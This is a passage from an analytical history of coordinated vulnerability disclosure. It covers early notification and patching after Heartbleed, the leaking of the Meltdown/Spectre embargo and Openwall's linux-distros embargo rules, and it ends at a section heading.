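| Red Hat | 6 April, US time | OpenSSL | Packages OpenSSL and could alert other distributors |
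| SUSE, FreeBSD | 7 April, hours before release | Red Hat | Package OpenSSL for their users |
| Debian, Ubuntu | 7 April, a warning without details | Red Hat | Package OpenSSL for their users |
| Amazon Web Services, Yahoo, Twitter | At release | The public announcement | Could protect their own customers or users |
| Cisco, Juniper | At release | The public announcement | Make network equipment, some of it containing OpenSSL |

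Accounts conflict over who told Cloudflare. Seifried thought it was Codenomicon or the Finnish centre. If the dates are right, it was neither, because Cloudflare patched three days before Codenomicon found the flaw. Eronen also says that Codenomicon told only the centre, which told only OpenSSL. Danen, also of Red Hat, wrote that OpenSSL hadn't told Cloudflare either. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, told eWeek that the news came from researchers involved in the discovery, which makes Google by far the most likely source. According to The Verge, a friend messaged a Cloudflare engineer and asked for an encryption key and a non-disclosure agreement before explaining anything.

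Akamai first said the OpenSSL team had told it about Heartbleed, then withdrew the claim when the team denied it. Facebook wouldn't say who had told it or when.

Accounts also differ on whether Debian was warned. On the night of the release, Perez wrote that neither Debian nor SUSE had been aware of the flaw, though the same message mentioned Red Hat's email. Meissner corrected this, saying that SUSE and the other members of the distributors' private list had received the warning that morning. Perez then admitted that Debian hadn't answered in time. Deslauriers, of Ubuntu's security team, said that Ubuntu had answered in time but got no reply before the flaw was public. Durumeric and colleagues count Debian, but not Ubuntu, among those who heard in advance. In practice, both knew only that something was wrong with OpenSSL.

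Red Hat's cautious arrangement failed because distributors had to wait for answers. Its email left out the details, so each distributor had to ask for them. Seifried wrote that Red Hat's team worked around the world and that anyone asking would have had "a very prompt response". But Sidhpurwala, who had sent the email, said that some requests arrived during his night and that he saw them the next day, when there was no point in answering.

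Google kept the flaw secret even from some of its own staff. The Verge reports that some minor Google services were caught off guard on 7 April because Google's engineers hadn't dared tell the whole company, and Durumeric and colleagues list Chromium, Google's open-source browser project, among those who heard with the public. Google's fix was still visible from outside. In records of encrypted connections from seven research and university networks, Durumeric and colleagues found Google switching off heartbeats at least 12 days before the flaw became public. Anyone watching similar traffic at the time had a clue about where to look.

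### Content networks or distributors

Opinions of the process depended a good deal on who had heard early. Cloudflare, in *Staying ahead of OpenSSL vulnerabilities*, called it a successful example of responsible disclosure. John Edgar of DigitalOcean, a cloud company that had to patch in a hurry on 7 April, told eWeek that the process was "absolutely atrocious".

There is a good argument for telling content networks. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher and one of Durumeric's co-authors, told The Verge that these networks needed a head start because an attacker could steal a server's private key undetected. A content network holds keys for many websites, so one patch protects all of them and one theft can expose them. Cloudflare's later decision to revoke all its customers' certificates was the main reason that GlobalSign, which had issued them, revoked 56,353 certificates in two days.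 Akamai claimed to carry 15 to 20% of all web traffic, according to Netcraft's *revoke the time is nigh*. Telling two companies is also much less risky than telling hundreds.

Early notice could only limit future thefts, though. Akamai's *Heartbleed Update* (2014) acknowledged that passwords and session cookies (the tokens that keep users logged in) could have leaked from its network at any time from August 2012 until it patched. Netcraft reports that Akamai found a fault in a patch it had relied on to protect keys, and decided to replace all its customers' certificates.

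The argument also doesn't justify a full week. Cloudflare seems to have patched on the day it heard, or very soon after. If it had heard on 5 April, it would still have been ready for the release. The extra days protected its customers only from someone who already knew of the flaw, and they meant that more people had to keep the secret for longer.

Distributors need the time more, and they have more people depending on them. Without a distributor's package, a server's owner had no easy way to close the hole, because no configuration setting turned heartbeats off. The owner had to rebuild OpenSSL from its source code with a special option, which Durumeric and colleagues thought was probably more work than updating it. In their first scan of popular websites, about 90% of the vulnerable ones ran Apache or Nginx, two free web servers commonly used on Linux.

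On 7 April these people had nothing to install. Even Red Hat, which had heard the day before, was not ready. eWeek reports that packages for Fedora, Red Hat's community version of Linux, came at 11 p.m. and that customers of Red Hat's main product waited until early the next day. An Ubuntu developer expected packages "tomorrow at the earliest". Perez thought even the planned two days were a bit short for Debian, but that Debian would have managed.

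Telling Amazon would not have solved this. Two of Amazon's networks contained 8.7% of the vulnerable web servers that Durumeric and colleagues found on 9 April, but Amazon doesn't directly manage its customers' machines. Many of those customers would still have needed a patched package from Ubuntu or Debian.

Google and OpenSSL could easily have told both content networks and distributors, so the argument for telling content networks doesn't justify leaving distributors until the last day. It is harder to see why Facebook heard and Yahoo didn't, since both ran huge sites of their own and neither supplied OpenSSL to the rest of the web. People close to the security world in Silicon Valley told the Illawarra Mercury that Facebook and Cloudflare probably found out through their engineers, who regularly talked to Google's.

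Gray defended this approach, saying that groups given advance notice "always leak like sieves", so it is better to tell individuals one trusts personally. The DNS case counts against his first claim, since about 150 vendors were contacted and the details stayed secret until after the release. Personal trust is a reason to expect someone to keep quiet, but it has little to do with how many people that person can protect. Relying on it also favours companies whose staff already know the finder. Willy Susilo, a computer scientist at the University of Wollongong, complained that Google had leaked the flaw to "their friends, basically".

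### What the scans measured

Durumeric and colleagues began scanning the internet on 9 April, about 48 hours after Heartbleed became public, so they had to estimate how many sites had been vulnerable at the start. Their estimate covered only those of the million most popular websites that supported encryption.

The upper limit for the estimated share of these sites that were vulnerable is about 55%, because 60% supported heartbeats and 91% of those ran web server software known to be affected. The lower limit is about 24%, based on data from before the release. About 33% of sites supported newer encryption features that OpenSSL had introduced in the same version as the flaw, and 73% of those ran affected software. At least 44 of the 100 most popular sites were vulnerable.

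| Time after publication | Sites measured | Share still vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| At publication (estimate) | Top million, with encryption | 24–55% |
| 22 hours | Top 10,000, with encryption | 15% |
| 2 days | Top million, with encryption | 11.5% |
| 2 days | All encrypted web servers | 6% |
| 8 weeks | Top million, with encryption | 3.1% |
| 8 weeks | All encrypted web servers | 1.9% |

The 22-hour figure comes from a scan by another researcher, Al-Bassam, who found 630 vulnerable sites among about 4,300. All these shares are slightly too low, because the Michigan scanner missed 6.5% to 10.5% of vulnerable machines and Al-Bassam's may have missed some too.

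Roughly half to four-fifths of the vulnerable popular sites had been fixed by 9 April, the day the release was due. That is far quicker than in 2008, when about a sixth of the vulnerable DNS servers in one sample were fixed in the first week. Popular websites have more staff than the average operator, and this time anyone could read exactly what the flaw did.

Most of the harm from excluding distributors therefore probably fell within the first day or two. Attackers were quick enough to use that time. The Finnish decoy servers recorded probes about two and a half hours after publication, when most distributors had no patched packages. Durumeric and colleagues recorded the first attempt on the networks they were monitoring 21 and a half hours after publication. By the end of April they had counted 5,948 attempts from 692 machines, although two services that let people test websites accounted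 for about two-thirds. Some attacks did damage. eWeek's *Heartbleed a Year Later* reports that Canadian police arrested a 19-year-old student over attacks on the country's tax agency, and eWeek's *Heartbleed Saga Continues* mentions an attacker who used the flaw to get past a company's VPN (its private network connection).

Durumeric and colleagues conclude that poor coordination delayed patching. This is very likely true, but their scans can't show how much it delayed patching. Nobody measured the share of vulnerable servers hour by hour on the first day, when the missing packages mattered most. The scans also didn't separate servers by distributor, so one can't compare SUSE's users with Ubuntu's. The study also contradicts itself about Yahoo, the best-known company left out. It reports that all of the top 100 sites had patched within 48 hours, but elsewhere that Yahoo took longer. Twitter's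 main site wasn't vulnerable, so being left out probably did it little harm.

Two more days of preparation would have changed little for the servers that stayed vulnerable for weeks, because patched packages had long been available by then. In a full scan on 24 April, 56% of the roughly 589,000 vulnerable machines were devices such as printers, firewalls and network storage, and many of their owners probably had no fix to install. Leaving equipment makers out of the early notice may have contributed to that, but a maker with no fix ready 17 days after disclosure would hardly have finished one by 9 April, even if told early.

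A direct message helped some of the rest. Three weeks after publication, Durumeric and colleagues looked up the contacts responsible for vulnerable machines, leaving out the devices, and randomly divided them into two groups. They emailed the first group on 28 April and the second on 7 May. After eight days, 39.5% of the first group had begun patching, compared with 26.8% of those who had not yet received an email. All 17 contacts who answered a survey had already known about Heartbleed, but several had missed the machines in question or didn't control them directly. The emailed lists of vulnerable machines were evidently useful even after weeks of headlines, and sending them required no secrecy.

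Operators handled certificates much worse than patches. Of the popular sites still vulnerable on 9 April, only 10% replaced their certificates within a month, and 14% of the sites that did so kept the same private key, which made the replacement pointless. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (2014) covered all the vulnerable certificates on the top million sites, including those of operators who had reacted at once. Three weeks after the flaw was disclosed, more than 73% of these certificates had not been reissued and more than 87% had not been revoked. In *keys left unchanged in many heartbleed replacement certificates*, Netcraft counted over 30,000 certificates that had been revoked and reissued with the old key.

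This makes the first hours more important than the patching figures suggest. A key stolen on the evening of 7 April probably still worked in May, even if the site had patched the next morning. This supports Weaver's argument for protecting content networks before the release, and it also supports having packages ready for everyone else.

### The next release, in June

OpenSSL had a chance to do better on 5 June 2014, when it fixed seven more flaws, including one that let an attacker between two computers interfere with their encrypted connection. *OpenSSL seven security fixes* (Solar Designer, 2014) reproduces Cox's timeline of the preparations.

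OpenSSL heard about the most serious flaw on 1 May. From 21 May, two large infrastructure providers, which Cox didn't name, helped to test the fix. Operators again learned of the flaw before distributors, but this time they were helping to test a fix for everyone. On 2 June, three days before the release, OpenSSL alerted the distributors' private list and offered the patches to any member who asked. Red Hat got them at 07:10, Debian at 07:50 and Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, at 11:50. SUSE and Amazon, which has its own version of Linux for cloud customers, got them the next day. Cox sent the details himself, encrypted, to each distributor in turn.

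On 3 June OpenSSL also told a private group of operators, and some of its paying customers, that an update was coming on the 5th, but not what it would fix. Eronen had wanted something like this in April, when he said vendors should at least have heard that something big was about to happen.

Solar Designer, who founded Openwall, thought the notice to distributors was "just right", but was a bit worried that OpenSSL had known of the flaw since 1 May. June was an easier case than April because OpenSSL had no comparable scare about a second finder and could keep to its date. Even so, the distributors' use of their three days is the best evidence for telling them in advance. At 14:00 on the first day, Red Hat found a fault in one of the patches. At 17:00 Canonical found another, which broke something that had worked before, and OpenSSL sent out a corrected version at 18:20. Without the early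 notice, both faults would have reached the public. In April the distributors had about eleven hours between Red Hat's email and the announcement, and Ubuntu's team spent more than half of that time waiting for a reply.

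## Keeping a secret across an industry for seven months: Meltdown and Spectre

In June 2014 OpenSSL's distributors had three days to test a fix that already existed. Fixing Meltdown and Spectre, two kinds of flaw in computer processors, was a much larger job because chipmakers, operating system makers, browser makers and cloud companies all had to change their products. From June 2017 they tried to keep the flaws secret for more than seven months, but the secret came out six days early, largely through public changes to Linux. Many organisations that had to respond, including the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), learned of the flaws from the news.

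### How a processor leaks memory

A processor needs several hundred clock cycles to read something from main memory. To save time, it keeps recently used data in a cache, a small store that it can read far more quickly. When a program's next step depends on data that hasn't arrived yet, the processor also guesses what the step will be and starts on it, a technique called speculative execution. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards the results and takes the right path, so the program still produces the right answer.

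However, the processor doesn't undo everything. Data that it fetched by mistake stays in the cache, and an attacker can find out what is there by timing. Paul Kocher, one of the researchers who found Spectre, explained the attack at a workshop in October 2018, and the National Academies' *Workshop Context and the Story of Spectre* records his talk. Here is a simplified version, for a single byte of secret data:

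1. The attacker runs a program on the same processor as the victim's program and tricks the processor into a wrong guess, so that it runs some of the victim's instructions that it should have skipped.
2. These instructions read a secret byte from the victim's memory. A byte has a value from 0 to 255, and the instructions use that value to choose one of 256 memory locations to read next.
3. The processor detects the wrong guess and discards both results, but the chosen location is still in the cache.
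4. The attacker reads all 256 locations and times each one. One comes back much faster than the rest, and its number is the secret byte.

By repeating this, the attacker can read passwords, encryption keys and anything else in the victim's memory.

Meltdown is more direct. The attacker's own program tries to read memory that belongs to the kernel, which ordinary programs may not read. A vulnerable processor fetches the data before it finishes checking permission. It then blocks the read, but the data has already left the same kind of trace in the cache. According to Communications of the ACM, Meltdown affected most Intel processors and some Arm designs but apparently no AMD ones. Spectre affected all three companies' chips.

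Unlike Heartbleed, these flaws had no simple patch. Speculative execution was working as designed, so each part of the industry had to make the attacks harder in its own products. Chipmakers wrote new microcode, the low-level instructions that control a processor. Operating system makers had to separate the kernel's memory more strictly from that of ordinary programs, and some of their changes worked only with the new microcode. Browser makers had to act because a malicious web page can run code on a visitor's computer. Cloud companies were the most exposed because their customers share processors, so one customer could read another's data.

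All of this together was only a partial remedy. Art Manion, who managed vulnerability analysis at CERT/CC, told a Senate committee that most of the flaws would need new hardware (Manion (2018), in *Written Testimony of Art Manion*). Kocher thought factories might keep making vulnerable designs for up to 30 years.

### Why the companies wanted more than 90 days

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in any company's products, normally gives vendors 90 days before it publishes what it found. On 1 June 2017 one of its researchers, Jann Horn, emailed Intel, AMD and Arm. The Verge's *Keeping Spectre secret* (2018) reports that Horn gave the three chipmakers just enough detail to get their attention and left them to work out who else was affected. He had not yet told the rest of Google, and he asked the chipmakers not to share the information "unnecessarily".

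The usual deadline would have fallen on 30 August. In a letter to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, Intel (2018) wrote that Project Zero eventually extended it to 9 January, after consulting the companies working on the fixes. Some extension was necessary because computer makers could not test microcode that Intel had not finished, and cloud companies had to try the new software on their own machines before restarting thousands of them.

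But the companies didn't use all of the extra time well. Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman told eWeek (2018) that kernel developers heard nothing until 25 October, and then heard only rumours, only because "another very large operating system vendor" had pressed Intel to tell them. By that day, 146 of the embargo's planned 222 days had passed. Linux runs most cloud servers, so its developers had a large part of the fix to write. It is therefore hard to know how much of the seven months the fixes needed and how much was lost to secrecy.

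Most of the dates below come from The Verge. The dates for Arm's partners come from *Testimony of Joyce Kim* (2018), by Arm's chief marketing officer. The date for computer makers comes from a leaked Intel memo described in The Register's *Intel alerted Chinese cloud giants 'before US govt' about CPU bugs*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2017 | Horn writes to Intel, AMD and Arm |
| By about 11 June | Arm tells the partners that design their own chips |
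| July | Google's incident response team learns of the flaws |
| 25 October | Linux kernel developers hear rumours |
| November | Microsoft sends an early patch to its Insiders, who test new versions of Windows |
| 29 November | Intel tells a group of computer makers |
| 3 December | A team at Graz University of Technology finishes its own attack and emails Intel |
| 14 December | Amazon warns cloud customers of restarts on 5 January |
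| 18 December | Linux takes in an unusually hurried change |
| 26 December | An AMD engineer explains in public why AMD's chips are safe |
| Late December | FreeBSD, a free operating system, gets a briefing |
| 2 January 2018 | The Register reports a design flaw in Intel's processors |
| 3 January | An outsider shows a working attack, and Google ends the embargo |
| 9 January | Planned release date |

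The Graz researchers expected their report to be news to Intel. After nine days, Intel told them that it already knew about the flaws, that the matter was top secret, and when they could publish. In 2014, OpenSSL had published within hours of learning about a second discovery of the same flaw. But OpenSSL had a finished patch, whereas most people would have had nothing to install if the flaws had been published in December 2017. Keeping to the date was reasonable, but the companies should also have taken the second report as a warning that others could find the flaws.

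### How outsiders worked it out

Linux developers discuss and change their code in public, so they couldn't hide their work, but an earlier patch gave them a cover story. In mid-2017 the Graz team had published KAISER, which kept the kernel's memory separate from that of ordinary programs. The Taipei Times (2018) reports that the researchers meant it to stop a lesser attack, one that reveals where the kernel sits in memory, and did not yet know that it would also help against Meltdown. Linux developers could therefore work on a version of KAISER, called page table isolation, and truthfully say that it stopped the lesser attack.

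The DNS patch in 2008 had hidden its purpose in much the same way. This time people noticed the hurry. The change made Linux slower, which kernel developers normally resist, and emails from a month earlier suggested that they also planned to add it to old versions. On 18 December Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, accepted a related patch one day after a new version came out, although it would normally have waited for the next version. Two days later the Linux journalist Jonathan Corbet wrote that the work had "all the markings of a security patch".

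Outsiders now knew that the kernel's memory was leaking, but they didn't know how until AMD revealed it. The Linux patch treated AMD's processors as vulnerable and would have slowed them down, so on 26 December an AMD engineer, Tom Lendacky, wrote to the public kernel mailing list to explain why they didn't need it. He said AMD's chips did not allow a program to reach more privileged data, "including speculative references". Nobody had publicly mentioned speculation before, and Chris Williams of The Register told The Verge that this "was the trigger".

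Published research revealed much of the rest. In July the researcher Anders Fogh had described a failed attempt to read kernel memory through speculative execution, which showed what a successful attack would look like. On 28 December a researcher known as brainsmoke presented related work at a conference in Leipzig. The Register put the clues together in its article of 2 January. The next morning brainsmoke got an attack working and posted a screenshot. Google ended the embargo at 2 p.m. Pacific time that day.

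Williams defended the article by saying that anyone clever enough to exploit the flaw "probably could have worked it out without us". He was mostly right, because the essential clue had been on a public mailing list for a week and brainsmoke was already working on the same problem. But the article put the clues in one place for people who had not been following the Linux lists, a week before many patches were due.

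By the last day, the embargo mainly kept people who could have given accurate answers from speaking. On a FreeBSD mailing list, Royce replied to users worried by The Register's story with a link to code that supposedly demonstrated the flaw. Bryan Drewery, a developer, reminded everyone that FreeBSD was still under embargo and would probably make no official statement yet (Royce and Drewery, 2018).

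As in 2008, Schneier, in *The Effects of the Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities*, thought the number of companies involved made the secret hard to keep. But the clues came from people doing necessary work on the fix and from AMD, one of the first three companies notified, rather than from companies on the edge of the group. Leaving out the smaller cloud providers and CERT/CC therefore did nothing to prevent this leak, although telling them might have caused an earlier one.

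Manion thought a long embargo was unlikely to hold in a case this large, and noted that public information had begun to appear in November. He wanted shorter embargoes for cases with more parties. But such cases also take longer to fix, so the chipmakers could have staggered the notice by studying the problem in a small group and then, several weeks before the release, telling everyone else who had work to do.

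### Which companies knew

Manion's testimony sets out who should be told about a flaw and in what order. The companies that made the flawed component come first, in this case Intel, AMD and Arm. Companies that build on it come next, such as Microsoft, Apple and Google, which all make operating systems. Major service providers and operators of critical infrastructure come last, and only in rare cases. He considered Meltdown and Spectre such a case because cloud customers were particularly at risk.

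Intel told the House committee it had done something similar. A core group developed the defences, and Intel then gave computer makers and cloud companies what they needed to test and install them. Because Intel sells components, it depends on those customers to get updates to users. Arm quickly told the partners that design their own chips from its architecture, because only they could check those chips. Partners that use Arm's finished designs heard in January 2018, since Arm would write the fixes for them.

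Both policies make sense in theory, but nobody was responsible for the full list of companies to inform. Google told the House committee that it left vendors to decide whom to inform, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel, AMD, Google Respond To US Government Meltdown/Spectre Inquiry* (2018), and AMD told no one. So whether a company heard about the flaws depended largely on whether it was an important Intel customer. Kocher recalled at the workshop that some companies got regular information while others got none, and that miscommunication and competing interests made the process chaotic.

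The divide between companies with and without early notice was sharpest among cloud providers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had protections in place before the details came out. Joyent, a smaller American provider owned by Samsung, learned of the flaws when the public did. "Other folks had a six-month head start," said its chief technology officer, Bryan Cantrill. "We're scrambling."

Other excluded providers shared what they could find out. The trade publication Data Center Dynamics reports that Scaleway, a French hosting company, contacted two competitors, Packet and OVH, and that the three set up a Slack channel with DigitalOcean, Linode and Vultr. Exoscale, Nexcess and prgmr.com joined later, followed by Tata Communications, members of the Red Hat and Ubuntu teams, and Amazon, which had known about the flaws for months. Scaleway blamed "incomplete information provided by hardware manufacturers".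 Packet's head of engineering said the channel had replaced "a painfully slow game of telephone". DigitalOcean had also complained after Heartbleed that it was excluded from early notice.

Cloud companies had a stronger case for early notice of Meltdown than content networks had for early notice of Heartbleed. A customer who rents part of a server can patch its own system, but only the provider can stop another customer on the same machine from attacking through the host. The largest providers also had the most customers, and Google's response team wrote Retpoline, one of the best defences against Spectre. But Joyent's customers depended on their provider as much as Amazon's did, so size can justify telling Amazon first but not leaving Joyent uninformed until the day of the release.

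### Linux distributions and FreeBSD

Linux distributors usually handle serious flaws together, and the kernel's security team brings in whoever is needed. Kroah-Hartman said Intel instead dealt with Red Hat, SUSE and Canonical separately and forbade them to talk to each other. In an account reproduced in MacSurfer's *Linus Torvalds talks frankly about Intel security bugs*, he added that Intel never told Oracle, which has its own Linux distribution, and that Debian "wasn't allowed to be part of the disclosure". The developers pleaded with Intel until it let them talk to each other in the last week of December, about two weeks before the planned release and a week before the actual one.

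In his slides from later that year, *Spectre, Meltdown, Forshadow, and Linux*, Kroah-Hartman (2018) complained that Intel had notified companies but not developers, and that this had delayed the fixes. He said that most of the world runs kernels that do not come from a company. If he was right, an embargo limited to Red Hat, SUSE and Canonical would have missed most Linux users even if it had worked perfectly.

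FreeBSD got a private briefing only in late December, under a non-disclosure agreement. Its security team's *Response to Meltdown and Spectre* (2018) says the late notice delayed its fixes. Intel told the House committee that informing more technology companies was "not likely to increase the speed" of the response. FreeBSD's experience contradicts that, at least for organisations that had to write their own patches.

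Manion suggested that a coordinator may have to delay notifying a vendor whose own policy is to publish sooner than the embargo allows. This would be a fair reason to tell an open-source project in December instead of June, but it wouldn't explain why Intel kept Red Hat, SUSE and Canonical from talking to each other once all three had agreed to the embargo.

Unlike some other developers, Jiri Kosina thought the fixes had come in time. He wrote in September 2018, in the mailing-list discussion of embargoes that includes Greg KH, that the developers had managed to get them into Linux and the distributions by then. But he called the process completely irregular and said it had done permanent personal and commercial damage to almost everyone who took part.

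### Should the companies have told the government?

On 24 January 2018 the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to Intel, AMD, Arm, Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft to ask who had proposed the embargo and when they had told the authorities. SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* (2018) reports that, by their own answers, none of the seven had told either US-CERT, the emergency response team at DHS, or CERT/CC before the flaws became public. The Senate Commerce Committee then questioned twelve companies and held a hearing in July. Its chairman, John Thune, said only IBM had reported contacting the US government beforehand, according to MeriTalk (2018). MeriTalk also reported that Arm had given advance notice, but Kim's written testimony shows that this notice covered only a later variant of the flaws.

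Intel had planned to brief governments before 9 January but said the leak prevented it. It did not give the committee a date for the briefings. In techpartner.news' *Intel didn't tell US govt about Meltdown, Spectre until they went public*, Reuters reported a second reason, that Intel saw no need to tell the authorities because hackers had not used the flaws. In the letter itself, Intel made this point when asked about the risk to critical infrastructure. It said it had found "no indication" of attacks and thought most industrial control systems were at low risk because outsiders can't easily run programs on them. It also argued that telling the operators would not have produced fixes any faster.

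The lack of known attacks is a weak reason for silence, because these attacks are very hard to detect. In its letters of 15 February, the Senate Commerce Committee (2018) asked companies whether they could detect exploitation, and Kim testified that Arm could not. Intel's reasoning about infrastructure is better, since an operator can't install a patch that doesn't exist. However, an operator can plan for one and decide in advance which machines are safe to restart.

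Leaving CERT/CC out of the early notice caused problems within hours. Will Dormann, a senior analyst there, told The Verge that his team learned of the flaws when the researchers' websites went live. The team had to write an advisory immediately, and its first version gave replacing the processor as the only solution. That was technically correct, but no organisation could replace every processor it owned. A few days later the team changed its advice to installing patches. "I would have liked to have known", Dormann said, because earlier notice would have let the team write a more accurate document.

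Senators were more worried that Chinese companies had known first. The Wall Street Journal had reported in January that Intel told the computer maker Lenovo and Alibaba, which runs China's largest cloud service, before it told the US government. The committee confirmed that the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei had also received early notice, according to CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles* (2018). Senator Bill Nelson called the failure to tell the government "baffling and also inexcusable".

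Jake Williams, a security executive who had worked for the US National Security Agency, told the Journal it was a "near certainty" that Beijing knew, because Chinese authorities routinely monitor such communications. He was inferring this from how the Chinese state usually behaves, and nobody has produced evidence that it learned of the flaws early or used them. Alibaba called the idea that it had shared the information "speculative and baseless". Lenovo said a non-disclosure agreement protected Intel's information, but that would not stop a government from reading the companies' messages.

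Even if Williams was right, leaving out Lenovo would have been a poor remedy. Lenovo had to deliver updates to its users, in the United States and elsewhere, and it had advice ready on 3 January. Thune himself said that Huawei's involvement was "perhaps necessary". The senators' complaint makes more sense as an argument for telling their own government too. If a foreign government could learn of the flaws through its companies, not telling DHS put American defenders at a disadvantage without protecting the secret.

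Companies have their own reasons to hesitate before telling governments about a flaw. Governments are both their customers and their regulators, Manion noted, and a company that tells one government has to explain why it didn't tell the others. A government might also use the flaw for spying. He suggested choosing governments that would keep the embargo and use the information only for defence, and mentioned a Microsoft programme that gives qualified governments five days' notice of vulnerabilities. Meltdown and Spectre became public six days before the planned date, so five days' notice would have come too late.

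Manion would have told CERT/CC and DHS. In 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, he knew of no leak by DHS's response teams and only a few by organisations that CERT/CC had notified. He had an interest in CERT/CC's being included, but the record is still relevant, and his team's faulty advisory illustrates the benefit of early notice. Telling CERT/CC is also easier to justify than telling a government department, because it belongs to a university and a few weeks' notice would have let it prepare advice that everyone could use. However, it works closely with DHS, so a company that wants to keep governments out may see little difference between the two.

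The hearing produced no agreement on a remedy. Senator Maggie Hassan wanted ways to require the government's suppliers to notify DHS promptly. Thune told reporters he would rather see prompt notification happen "without Congress mandating a solution" (Nextgov, *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures*, 2018). Manion also preferred a voluntary approach. He said companies used to inform the government promptly and that he was "stumped" about why they hadn't this time.

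### Patches that caused new problems

Many of the first updates went wrong. The table lists the examples in Manion's testimony.

| Update or system | Problem |
|---|---|
| Intel microcode | Made computers unstable |
| First Meltdown updates for Windows 7 and Server 2008 | Let any user read kernel memory and take full control of the machine |
| Windows updates on some AMD computers | Stopped them from starting |
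| Windows updates on machines with certain antivirus programs | Stopped the antivirus from working and could affect later security updates |
| Lenovo computers running SUSE | Could stop working altogether |
| Pulse VPN program on Windows | Could not connect |
| Dell computers | Behaved unpredictably |

The faulty updates for Windows 7 and Server 2008 were worse than Meltdown, the flaw they were meant to fix. Meltdown let an attacker read the kernel's memory, and the updates made that easier and also let the attacker take control of the machine.

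Secrecy is a more likely cause of most of these failures than a lack of early notice, because it kept the updates away from people who might have found the faults. Intel had known since June, and Microsoft was distributing its first patches in November, so a lack of notice can't explain most of what went wrong. Kocher said the rush had left limited time for testing the microcode. Torvalds said kernel developers couldn't use their "usual open methods", which made the work much more painful. Outside testers had made a real difference to OpenSSL's patches in June 2014.

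The early release made things worse for some. An interviewee told All About Circuits, an electronics website, that many people were still testing on 3 January because they expected to have until the 9th. But Intel had already had months to work on its microcode, so six more days would probably not have fixed it. The flaws were also unusually difficult to fix because they involved parts of the processor that few programmers understand, and Manion blamed that complexity as well as the short notice. Nobody can say how many of the faults a wider group would have caught.

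The antivirus problem shows that such a group might have to include companies that have no part of the flaw to fix. Users couldn't safely install the patches until their antivirus software worked with them. Microsoft warned several antivirus makers weeks ahead so that they could avoid conflicts, according to Wccftech's *Intel in Hot Water for Hiding Meltdown & Spectre Bugs from Government Officials* (2018), but The Verge found that antivirus programs had still blocked many of the patches.

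Faulty patches matter more when the danger is small, as it was for many users. Manion thought that public attention had probably exceeded the real risk, and that individuals might gain little from the updates. He said operators of industrial control systems and other safety-critical equipment should not install them without significant testing. The updates also slowed computers. One early test of the PostgreSQL database found a 17% drop in performance. A hospital or power company therefore faced a difficult choice in January, with little time to study it. In July, Thune and Greg Walden, the chairman of the House committee, wrote to CERT/CC that late notice to companies that must test patches extensively "can significantly increase the risks" (Senate Commerce Committee, *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities*, 2018).

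Manion still called the process "reasonably successful". Competing companies had cooperated, and the large providers had protected many users at once. His main criticism was that the companies had gone too far in trying to prevent a leak. Katie Moussouris, who helped write the international standards on disclosure, was less critical, telling The Verge that this was "probably the best that could have been done". Manion's view fits the evidence better. Moussouris was right that nobody could have managed such a large case cleanly, but Intel could have let the Linux distributors talk to each other in October, and a call to CERT/CC in December would have had little downside.

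The companies' behaviour later in 2018 suggests they could have handled Meltdown and Spectre better. When a fourth variant of the flaws appeared, Arm briefed DHS in advance and gave the affected users of its finished designs about a month's notice. Intel gave Linux developers somewhat more notice of its next serious processor flaw, L1TF, than it had of Meltdown and Spectre. Thomas Gleixner, a kernel developer who worked on both cases, wrote in the same discussion as Greg KH that Intel had allowed everyone involved to talk to each other this time.

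## Writing rules for who is told and for how long

Intel let Linux developers talk to each other while they prepared the L1TF fix, but nobody could have forced it to. In 2014 and 2017, early notice depended largely on personal contacts and on who was an important customer. Written rules let outsiders see who qualifies, what recipients may do with the information and how they can lose their place. The main sets of rules differ on who should hear early. Laws in China and the European Union also require companies to tell governments about flaws, whether or not the other participants in an embargo agree.

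### A list that distributors apply to join

Openwall's private mailing list for Linux distributors, linux-distros, had a time limit on embargoes years before it had published entry requirements. The maximum was 14 days until January 2012, when Openwall (2012) allowed up to 19 days for flaws reported on a Thursday or Friday so that the release could wait until the start of a week. The maximum is now 14 days again, and Openwall prefers fewer than seven.

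Openwall also publishes how long each embargo lasted. Three from early 2026 took 11.74, 13.66 and 14.15 days. The longest covered several flaws in AppArmor, a Linux security component, and ran about four hours over the 14-day limit because the patches had not yet appeared in the public kernel code. At least in these three cases, people roughly kept to the limit but used nearly all of it.

In June 2017 Openwall (2017) published its entry requirements and asked distributors to apply in public. There are now nine requirements. A distributor must have outside users and a record of quick fixes, must normally do more than rebuild another distribution, and must offer to share the work of running the list. Someone already on the list, or a long-standing member of Openwall's public list with no connection to the applicant, must also vouch for the applicant. Vouching still favours people with contacts,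 but anyone can now read the application and the objections to it, which wasn't possible when Facebook got early notice of Heartbleed and Yahoo didn't.

Members may tell only the colleagues who need to work on the fix, and only after those colleagues accept the same terms. They may not tell customers or the rest of their company, or quietly ship the fix early. A member that leaks must immediately warn the list and the person who reported the flaw, then investigate and explain how far the information spread. On the release date, the reporter must publish enough detail for distributors outside the list to fix the flaw.

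These rules work only if someone tells the list about the flaw. People who report kernel flaws must first go to the kernel's security team and wait for a fix. By then, the fix may already be in the public code. Openwall normally treats a flaw as public once its fix is public, so in May 2022 Solar Designer added an exception for flaws that the kernel team was handling or had just handled (*linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel*, 2022).

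The kernel team itself doesn't warn distributors. In April 2026 researchers published CopyFail, a kernel flaw that lets an ordinary user gain greater privileges, before distributors had a fix ready. Solar Designer asked the kernel team to give the list about a week's warning of such flaws in future. Greg KH (2026) refused in *CVE-2026-31431*, writing that if the team told anyone early, "we will have to tell everyone about everything", and that legal and government agencies would not accept any other policy.

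The kernel team did publish severity scores, but they were a poor substitute for a warning. Solar Designer counted 168 flaws that the team had scored on a single Saturday, four days before CopyFail made the news. The scores ran from 7.1 to 9.8, and CopyFail got 7.8, so a distributor had no reason to pick it out. If the kernel team won't warn distributors, only the finder can, and a finder may not know that the list exists.

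### OpenSSL's early notice has grown longer

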